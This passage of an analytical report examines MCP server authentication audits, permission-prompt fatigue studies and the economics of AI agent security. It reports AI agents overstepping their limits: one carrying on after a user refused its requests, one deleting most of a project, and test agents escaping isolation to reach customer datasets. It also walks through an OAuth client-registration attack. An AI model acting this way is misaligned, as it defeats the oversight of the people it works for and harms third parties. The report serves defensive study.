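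The easiest option was the most common, with 3,233 of the 7,973 (40.55 percent) offering their tools without a login. Another 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00 percent) used a static key or token.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, as the cost account predicts. But one belonged to a company's customer-management system and let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out the login by mistake. The researchers reported the vulnerability, which received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. They do not say how many open servers they examined, so the case shows that such exposures occur but not how often.

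Bloomberry (2026) tracked MCP servers that companies run for outside users, a group that grew from 425 in August 2025 to 1,412 in February 2026, and found that 38.7 percent required no login. That is close to Zhou and colleagues' figure, but these servers are harder to dismiss as experiments because companies run them for the public. Some presumably offer information that anyone may read, and for those, requiring no login is the right setting.

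### Convenience inside the secure option

Developers who chose OAuth were still drawn to convenient options. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. By far the most common flaw came from dynamic client registration, the automatic form of step 2 above, in which a client sends its details to the authorization server and immediately receives an identifier.

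Without automatic registration, connecting 50 agent applications to 200 servers would take 10,000 manual registrations. But an authorization server that registers any program without checks will also register an attacker's. On 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous visitor could register a client and have the login result sent to any web address.

An attacker can exploit this by registering a client that sends its results to his own website, then sending a support worker a link to the retailer's genuine login page. She sees the right address, signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker's site, and he exchanges it for a token that gives access to the orders. The one-time proof does not stop him, because he started the request and holds the random value. It protects only against someone who intercepts a code from another person's login, and 81 of the 119 servers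 did not enforce it. Seventy-two servers, many of them among those 81, did not show the user where the result would go.

The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth deployments. Zhou and colleagues began with the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, 46 percent of those with OAuth, because they could not test the others at scale. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 that sat behind strict corporate access controls. The remaining servers were easy for outsiders to register with and log in to, which made finding these flaws more likely. The result also does not show that OAuth is useless, because the attack on registration works only if a person follows a link and approves, whereas an attacker can use a server with no login without tricking anyone.

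The maintainers now prefer a replacement that removes part of this danger by having a client identify itself by a web address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server fetches the document that the client's maker published at that address and sends the code only to a destination listed there, so an attacker cannot attach his own website to a well-known application. He can still publish a document for his own application. The operator therefore still has to decide whom to trust, though, as Dissanayaka puts it, the new method moves that decision to the moment of the request. Makers of 50 applications need 50 documents instead of 10,000 registrations, so this version of the secure option is also convenient.

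A client should still fall back on automatic registration when an authorization server does not support the documents. If the server's operator changes nothing, clients will therefore keep using this weaker method.

### Why another audit found far less OAuth

A second audit, Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), found a much higher share of servers without OAuth. In July 2026, Padilla collected candidates from eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories and internet-wide scanners. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth. The comparable share in the study by Zhou and colleagues was about 70 percent, counting both servers with no login and servers with static keys.

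Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose his servers. He counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the handshake without credentials, and he did not test any that answered with a login error. This excluded many servers with a working login, so his sample underestimates the use of OAuth.

The 91.8 percent without OAuth includes servers that require a static key, though Padilla sometimes calls the whole group unauthenticated. In the one scan for which he reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) let visitors use their tools without a credential. The larger study found 40.55 percent, but its sample was different, so the two figures can't safely be compared directly.

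Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6 percent) were gone three days later. Some may have moved to another address, but many were probably experiments, and under the break-even rule a server that lasts a week almost never justifies $1,600 of setup. But only 9 of the 41 servers he rated critical disappeared in the same three days, and he suspects that the critical servers support real work. The numbers are small and he worked alone, but the results suggest that some long-lived servers with dangerous tools still have security that would be justified only for a short experiment.

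Static keys were also common in products from companies that specialize in security. Okta read the published configuration files of third-party plug-ins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. Of these plug-ins, 75 percent supported an API key, 20 percent a username and password, and 5 percent OAuth. Okta sells identity products, so it has an interest in the result, and its report does not give the number of plug-ins it counted. According to Okta, the security vendors offered the login methods their products already had because they were not prepared to build new ones for a single AI assistant. This explanation fits the break-even rule.

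### Whether hosted login has removed the cost

A developer today doesn't have to build most of this herself. She can buy login from an identity company, or put a gateway in front of the order server to check credentials before requests reach it. Cloudflare gives developers a ready-made OAuth library, which Bloomberry detected in at least 4.6 percent of company-run MCP servers. Anthropic says in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* that servers following the July 2026 rules can connect to corporate identity systems such as Microsoft's Entra or Okta without workarounds. If these services cut the setup from two days to two hours, F in the example falls to $200 and scoped access pays for itself in three months. Setup cost would then explain the lack of scoped access in old deployments better than in new ones.

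Adoption figures for 2026 show many companies using safer methods, usually alongside the old ones. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 technical leaders, mostly at large companies. Sixty-two percent said their organizations used role-based permissions for MCP servers, and 41 percent used federated token exchange, which lets a program trade proof of identity from one system for a token in another. But 59 percent were still planning or running pilots, so some of these answers may describe plans rather than current practice. Among the software companies surveyed, 40 percent named the cost of setting up or running MCP as an obstacle, and 64 percent named security concerns.

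Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity vendor Aembit, that found a similar mixture. More than half of the organizations said their agents used workload identities, which belong to a program rather than a person. Yet 43 percent still relied on shared or generic accounts, and 31 percent said agents sometimes ran under an employee's identity. Akeyless, which sells credential management, reports that every organization it surveyed used some persistent credentials for agents and only 45 percent used any short-lived ones. The first result sounds worse than it is because Akeyless counts OAuth tokens as persistent.

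Setting up login still takes work for some developers. Zuplo (2026), which sells a gateway, surveyed people who build with MCP in late 2025. Half named security and access control as their top challenge, and 24 percent ran servers with no login. All of these surveys come from vendors, and each covered a different group, so they cannot show whether secure setups are becoming more common. Atwell's report suggests that people would welcome easier secure setups. Forty percent of the developers gave agents access that continued after a task was finished. When asked what would make them confident enough to expand their use of agents, 47 percent of all respondents chose credentials that expire after each task.

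A hosted login also covers only one of the two connections. It controls who may call the order server, but the server still needs a credential for the database, and the MCP rules forbid it to pass along the caller's token. In Zuplo's survey, 58 percent of builders were putting MCP in front of an existing API, which already has its own keys and permissions. The retailer could add a gateway in an afternoon and require every support worker to sign in, while the order server kept using the master key. To replace that key, someone must find out which tables the agent reads, create a database role that can read only those, and check that nothing else in the company depends on the old key.

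## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Most of the work of a login is done once, but a permission prompt takes a little time whenever it appears. Suppose the retailer's engineer uses a coding agent to maintain the order server, and the agent asks her before it runs a shell command. Developers make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If she spends ten seconds on each of a hundred prompts, reading them takes about 17 minutes a day, which costs $25 at $90 an hour. Over a working year that comes to roughly $6,000, nearly four times the $1,600 that scoped access cost to set up in the earlier example, while turning the prompts off takes her a few seconds.

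### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Security specialists used to explain careless users as lazy or badly taught. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that many of them were making a sensible decision. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, looked at password rules, at advice on spotting fake websites by reading their addresses, and at certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a site's identity. His argument has five premises:

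1. People weigh the effort of following advice against the harm it would prevent, even if they never do the sum explicitly.
2. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it, often every day, while only the people who would otherwise have become victims benefit.
3. Victims are rare. Herley put the share of US users who fell for phishing (fake messages and sites that steal passwords) at 0.37 percent a year.
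4. Victims bear only part of the loss. Large US banks promised to refund stolen money, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported the theft within two days.
5. Advice is worth following only if its cost is smaller than the harm it prevents, or ΔCost < Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

Herley concluded that most of the security advice he examined demanded more effort from users than it saved them, so people were right to reject it. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing it up. The average user then loses a tenth of an hour a year, so advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack does. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Herley estimated that the average user lost 2.22 minutes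 a year to cleaning up after phishing, so checking addresses took 164 times as much time as the attack.

This result does not depend on the refunds. Herley estimated total US phishing losses at $60 million a year across 180 million online adults. If users had borne all of it, the average loss would have been 33 cents a year, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. He also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone. Almost all the warnings people saw came from legitimate sites with an expired or mismatched certificate, so people learned to click through them.

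Herley's argument is weaker where he infers the value of advice from what people do. He took users' refusal as evidence that the burden outweighed the benefit, and wrote that users understood the risks better than the experts. That is plausible for harms common enough to learn from, but an engineer who has never lost a database learns very little from another year without losing one. Herley himself complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeeded. He ended by saying that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security advice, and he wanted specialists to offer less of it, in order of importance.

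### When a prompt is worth reading

The same comparison works for a single permission prompt. Reading it pays when

p × r × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, r is the chance that reading the prompt catches the harm, d is the loss to the reader, and c is the cost of reading. In Herley's terms, p × r is the reduction in the chance of harm, and d is the harm. The engineer takes ten seconds to read the prompt at $90 an hour, so c is $0.25. The other numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

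| Request | p | r | d | Expected gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine command, counting the engineer's own loss | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $0.05 |
| Routine command, counting her employer's loss | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $1.00 |
| Routine command that is hard to interpret, counting her employer's loss | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| Deletion outside the project, counting the engineer's own loss | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $5.00 |

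An engineer who counts only her own loss would skip reading the routine command, although her employer would want her to read it. Both would want her to read the deletion, so the rule does not justify approving everything. With $1,000 of her own at stake and even odds of catching a problem, she should read any request she thinks has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful.

To apply the rule, she has to guess p before reading the prompt properly. A glance is enough when a command plainly deletes something, but not when the command comes from an attack planted in a web page, because the attacker will try to make it look ordinary.

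Even people who read approval prompts carefully can miss dangerous actions, because the usual prompt shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. A request to build a program looks just as routine when one of its dependencies contains code that reads the user's private keys.

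Attentive reviewers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions by hand agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). If r is low for these reasons, as in the third row of the table, reading a routine request may cost more than it saves, even when the whole $20,000 counts.

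### How users cut down on prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval, according to figures Anthropic released in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for prompts as 93 percent. Anthropic released the newer figures when it announced that automated review would replace most prompts as the default, so it had a reason to present prompts as ineffective. However, the figures come from its own usage records, and nobody else could have produced them.

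Many users also set up rules to reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule by hand that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent let the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5 and 43 percent figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If the latter, about a quarter of active users had in effect allowed everything.

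In all, 62 percent had either used the mode that skips every prompt or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These are very different acts, since a user may click "don't ask again" for something as harmless as listing files. A clearer figure is the 25 percent of interactive sessions that start with prompts off. Anthropic named the command-line flag that disables prompts `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so it has not hidden the risk from the people who use it.

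Settings files give a closer look at what people allow. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and the rule it proposes may cover a command with any arguments at all. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub:

- 22.2 percent let the agent delete files with the command `rm`.
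- 21.3 percent let it exchange data with any web address through `curl`.
- 14.5 percent let it run any Python script.
- 29.0 percent allowed `find`, a search tool that can also launch other programs, which some of these users may not have known.
- Only 1.1 percent contained any rule that forbade something.

Developers normally keep these settings files out of shared repositories because they describe one person's machine. The people in UpGuard's sample published theirs, so they may be less experienced or less careful than most, and UpGuard's percentages may be too high for developers in general. Anthropic's records don't depend on who publishes a file, and they also contain many broad rules. The two sets of percentages can't be compared directly, because a settings file covers one project and a user may have many projects.

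Saved rules help explain why loose settings last. The engineer clicks "don't ask again" in irritation, and the rule still applies months later, when she has forgotten it and the project now contains a production password. UpGuard advises developers to review their old rules for this reason. Wang and colleagues describe the same drift across products, where each "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and they found no systematic way to narrow them again.

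In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without prompts. Separately, one Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. These reports describe real damage, but they can't show how much riskier it is to switch prompts off, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 80 reports are also 28 percent of the total, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. The two figures cover different products and periods, but their similarity is a reason not to read the 80 reports as evidence of a higher accident rate.

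### Who notices a dangerous command

A direct test requires a request that the researchers already know is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

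Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code. A deleted database there would not have harmed them, so d was close to zero and, under the reading rule, they had hardly any reason to read. A developer guarding her own company's data would probably do better, though how much better is unknown. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to pay more attention than usual, which would make 13.6 percent too high.

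About 83 percent of testers approved dangerous commands even when they were fresh, which suggests that tiredness during the session was not the main problem. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking through, thought nothing was at stake, or not understood the commands.

The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly, in which case some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

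### What developers say about their habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. About a third (33.6 percent) said they had become less careful over time. People are often reluctant to admit carelessness, and the researchers think this last figure is probably an underestimate.

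The interviews explain some of the numbers. One practitioner said that a tool meant to save time loses its point if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. A third read every request and called it exhausting. This practitioner had once refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on with the work. The practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Someone who cannot tell whether a refusal worked gains less from refusing, and so gains less from reading the requests.

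People check some requests more carefully than others, though. Of the respondents, 76.6 percent were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent with unexpected ones. When the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake does less harm, 82.2 percent were more willing to approve. Someone following the reading rule would do much the same.

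Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found weaker signs of such sorting. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share who did so was lowest, though still 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and highest, at 36 percent, for access to the internet and connected services.

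Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because some harm never appears in the code, such as when an agent sends a password to an outside server but still writes a good program.

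Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are based on self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show what caused what.

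### Rules written before the work starts

A user could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

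The participants worked under one of three arrangements. Thirty-four approved or refused each action themselves. For 44 others, a model reviewed the actions first, let 8 of the 18 go ahead and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that nobody had requested. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

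People who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones, people with the automated review blocked 53.9 percent, and people who wrote rules blocked only about 40 percent. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the first group and 14.5 points behind the second. The 14.5-point difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for testing several comparisons.

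The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-information request in the simulated day was for something the participant had not asked for, so "never" would have blocked them all without getting in the way of the work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and "ask" must have felt like the cautious option.

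Fatigue alone does not explain this result. The rule writers saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so they should have been less tired, but they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions that reached them as prompts, against 40.3 percent in the group that judged everything. Even 18 prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to cause fatigue. Perhaps people who have already written a rule feel that the matter is under control. Yan could not test that, because the arrangements differed in several ways at once, and the participants had no real money or private messages at risk. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the others were full, though the result was much the same among the 94 who came before.

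### Fatigue or informed choice

The 97 percent approval rate is as consistent with careful reading as with Anthropic's interpretation that many users click through by reflex. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an attentive engineer who refuses only harmful requests will approve 99.99 percent. Users who approve 97 percent refuse 300 requests in 10,000, so at that rate of harm nearly all their refusals must have other reasons, such as a clumsy way of doing the job. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. Users may reject more plans because they look harder at them, or because plans are easier to read than commands and contain more to disagree with.

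Approval counts alone can't show whether people approve requests out of fatigue or by choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how long people take to review requests. The paper lists two warning signs, which are reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same and people spending no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. An engineer who skips reviewing only harmless requests would still slow down for complicated ones.

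Another method is to follow the same people over time while the difficulty of their work stays constant. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) does this with 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, and covers 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. From their least to their most experienced periods, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22 percent. The typical change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so neither easier work nor a general drift toward leniency explains the rise. Reviewers might still have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt in the middle of other work.

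Planting dangerous requests rules out justified trust as an explanation for approvals, because approving one is always a mistake. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted requests, but they had nothing of their own at stake. The most informative study would plant such requests at random moments in developers' real projects and record how long the developers spent on each one. None of these researchers has done that.

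There is good evidence that some people deliberately check AI tools less carefully. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the tool. At other times their attention slipped without their noticing. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking before each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in, which may be a better use of the same attention.

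Informed choice explains the settings files less well. An engineer who wanted fewer interruptions and understood her options could allow test commands and forbid deletion, but almost nobody in UpGuard's sample forbade anything. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with other safeguards. Some people probably accept a rule that Claude Code proposes without realizing how much it covers, which is neither fatigue nor a considered decision.

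The evidence suggests that attention to prompts starts low and falls further with repetition, while people save some of what remains for requests that look dangerous. Fewer and clearer prompts should help with fatigue and confusion, but they would do less about the problem in the first row of the table. Even an alert engineer who fully understands the command gains only five cents from giving it attention worth 25 cents, as long as most of the loss would fall on somebody else.

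## Who bears the loss when access is abused

The engineer who clicks through a prompt puts other people's money at risk, and so do her employer and the developers of the agent framework. Her employer, the retailer, decides how much to spend on protecting the customer database, but customers will suffer some of the harm if a thief copies it. The developers chose the software's default settings, and the theft would cost them almost nothing. Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecure computers to air pollution because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences.

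The classic evidence comes from cash machines, as Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud, while US banks suffered much less. Anderson and Moore attribute the British banks' fraud problem to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay.

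British banks spent more on security than US banks did, so putting the loss on the wrong people can lead to badly chosen protection as well as too little of it. A company that buys a filter for suspicious messages but leaves its agent with unrestricted access may also be choosing the wrong protection.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. The owner of an exposed agent has just as little reason to stop a stranger from using it against someone else.

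### The argument in four premises

Anderson was writing about banks and operating systems. Applied to agent frameworks, the argument runs as follows:

1. The maker of a framework chooses its defaults.
2. Much of the loss from a bad default falls on deployers, their customers and strangers.
3. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, so a more secure product earns no higher price.
4. Early users attract later ones, so speed pays.

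If all four conditions hold, makers spend less on security than they would if they bore the whole loss. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also warned that externalities may lead companies to underinvest in security for rational reasons.

Owners can turn on OpenClaw's sandbox, but the maintainers' default decides what happens on every machine whose owner does nothing. Anderson complained of something similar in Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system of the 1990s. It had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, so the controls often made no difference. He argued that compulsory security would have made the system less attractive to the application developers Microsoft needed.

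In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The owners of those datasets had no say in how OpenAI confined its agents. Because this was a test rather than an ordinary deployment, it shows that outsiders can bear the loss, but not how often a loose default causes one. The customer-management company that left its MCP server open is closer to the everyday case, and the contact details it exposed also belonged to other people.

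Deployers can also harm one another. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city where each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. Similarly, if the retailer gives five suppliers' agents the same key to its order server, the most careless supplier determines how safe the key is. Adding a sixth supplier cannot improve the key's security and may weaken it.

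Customers could at least influence a framework's maker through the prices they pay. The maker could charge deployers for better protection, and the retailer could pass the charge on to its customers, so the people at risk would be paying the company that chooses the defaults. Strangers buy nothing, so they have no such influence. Even for customers, prices often fail to have this effect, for the reason given in the third premise.

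The economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars drive good ones off the market. In Anderson's version, the market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and once buyers notice, they offer $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that software works the same way, and that even the vendor often doesn't know how secure its product is.

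PocketOS says it had no warning of how much its Railway token could do. A customer who doesn't know that a token is broad won't pay extra for a narrow one. Agent frameworks are similarly hard to judge, because one that checks every tool call looks the same in a demonstration as one that checks none. Dantuluri and Sundi had to read the source code of CrewAI and AutoGen to establish that neither had built-in authorization.

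MCP fits the fourth premise. Tool developers want to support the protocol that most agents use, and agent makers want the protocol with the most tools, so each new user makes MCP more valuable to the others. Anderson adds that software costs almost nothing to copy and that customers find it expensive to switch, so one product often ends up with most of the market. He considers it rational in such markets to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

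MCP spread quickly even though its first version had no login and later versions made it optional. Nobody knows whether requiring a login would have slowed adoption, but a developer who required one before most client applications supported it would have turned users away.

Anderson and Moore also predict that after a platform's owner wins its market, it will add excessive security to lock customers in. MCP does not fit that prediction well, because its maintainers later based login on an open standard and Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation.

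### How much a firm spends when others share the loss

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. In the model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. For a server on the public internet, it is reasonable to assume that an attack will occur, so L equals the loss from a breach.

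If the firm spends z dollars, the chance of a breach falls to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. With α = 0.0001 per dollar, the first $10,000 halves the chance, and halving it again takes another $20,000. The firm's gain from spending z is the expected loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

(v − v/(αz + 1)) × L − z

Each extra dollar avoids vαL/(αz + 1)² dollars of expected loss. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of loss. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

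z = (√(vLα) − 1)/α

If vLα is 1 or less, even the first dollar avoids no more than a dollar of loss, and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose v is 0.1 and a theft of the retailer's customer data would cost $1.6 million in total, including the harm to customers. The table shows how the retailer's choice depends on its share of that loss. The last column adds the retailer's spending to everyone's expected loss.

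| Loss the retailer bears | What it spends | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | $0 | 10% | $160,000 |
| $400,000 | $10,000 | 5% | $90,000 |
| $1.6 million | $30,000 | 2.5% | $70,000 |

A retailer that bears $400,000 of the loss has no reason to spend more than $10,000 on protection, because another $20,000 would reduce its own expected loss by only $10,000. That spending would also reduce everyone else's expected loss by $30,000. The others would gain enough to pay the retailer for the extra protection, but thousands of customers are unlikely to organize that.

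Even a retailer that bore the whole loss would accept a 2.5 percent chance of a breach. In this version of the model, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds a quarter of the expected loss, and it never exceeds about 37 percent in the other versions that Gordon and Loeb solved. A breach by itself therefore does not show that a company spent too little.

The model assumes a single period, a single threat and a risk-neutral firm, which treats a one in ten chance of losing $400,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $40,000. It also assumes the firm knows v, L and α, which few companies do. Two further assumptions matter more for agents.

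Gordon and Loeb assume no fixed costs, so every dollar buys some protection from the start. Logins and narrow credentials do have a fixed cost, because a half-built identity system protects nothing. The retailer that bears $400,000 of the $1.6 million loss gains $10,000 by spending the best amount, before any fixed cost, so a fixed cost above $10,000 would lead it to spend nothing. If it bore the whole loss, it would gain $90,000 and could absorb a much larger fixed cost, so fixed costs make the externality worse.

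In the model, the firm can reduce the chance of a breach but not the size of the loss. A narrow credential mainly reduces the size of the loss, as the earlier comparison of broad and scoped keys showed. The externality still has the same effect, because a retailer that bears a quarter of the loss counts only a quarter of what a narrower key saves.

### Deployers and vendors who do pay

Many large companies bear much of their own loss. A company whose agent deletes its production database loses sales and staff time even if its customers are unharmed. If the retailer in the example bore half of the $1.6 million loss, it would spend about $18,300, and the total cost to everyone would be about $74,900, only 7 percent above the lowest possible figure. Externalities are therefore a weak explanation for loose settings when the deployer bears at least half the loss, but they explain much more when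 the person choosing the settings bears only a small part of it.

Framework makers are usually in that position. Suppose 100 small firms use the same framework, and a breach would cost each of them $100,000. With the same v and α as before, none of them would spend anything on protection. If the maker could halve their risk by building a check for $50,000, the firms would save a total of $500,000 in expected losses, while the maker would save nothing. The maker could charge each firm $1,000 and leave everyone better off, but only if the firms could tell that the check worked.

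Some buyers now ask about controls on agents. For Okta's *Survey* (2026), AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. 98 percent said they would consider such controls when renewing software, but only 17 percent called them a significant requirement, while 59 percent called them a strong positive influence and 22 percent a moderate one. 69 percent said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta sells these controls, and people often say they will pay for security but then don't buy it. Still, the answers suggest that a vendor with good controls could win some business, which the lemons argument would rule out if buyers learned nothing about a product's security.

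Buyers who ask also need a way to check the answer. Certification is the usual solution, but Anderson found that it had incentive problems. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, the vendor paid for the evaluation and so had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Certification of agent frameworks could have the same problem if the makers paid for it.

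Some vendors add protections without waiting for a law or a certificate to require them. Atlassian added a login to its official MCP server, and Anthropic built an automated reviewer for Claude Code. Both companies have paying customers who know whom to blame if something goes wrong, and Atlassian also holds the customer data that its server gives access to. The outside developers of the earlier, less restrictive Atlassian server had neither the customers nor the data. This difference fits the argument that companies do more to prevent abuse when they have more to lose from it.

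This argument fits open-source authors less well. Many of them sell nothing, so it doesn't matter to them whether a secure version would earn a higher price, and they may have no profits to gain from speed. Anyone can read their code, which also weakens the third premise, since one careful reader can warn everyone else. Their motives also vary, as the different reasons behind the sandbox settings of OpenClaw and Nanobot show. But unpaid authors bear even less of the loss than companies do, and they seldom have $50,000 to spend on a check, so the second premise is the main explanation in their case.

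### Moving the loss back

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that spend too little on security when their clients cannot see the spending. In the model, a regulator can correct this equally well by requiring a minimum level of investment or by shifting losses from clients to firms. Laws that prescribe secure defaults take the first approach, while contracts, insurance and liability law can take the second.

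A contract can shift the loss to the vendor if the buyer is large enough to insist. The retailer could require its agent vendor to pay for any loss caused by access broader than the retailer requested. But individual consumers rarely negotiate, strangers have no contract with the vendor, and open-source licenses usually disclaim all liability.

Companies can also shift the loss to their customers. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). That policy alone would have left the bank in much the same position as the British banks, with less reason to prevent fraud. But it also blocked outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026).

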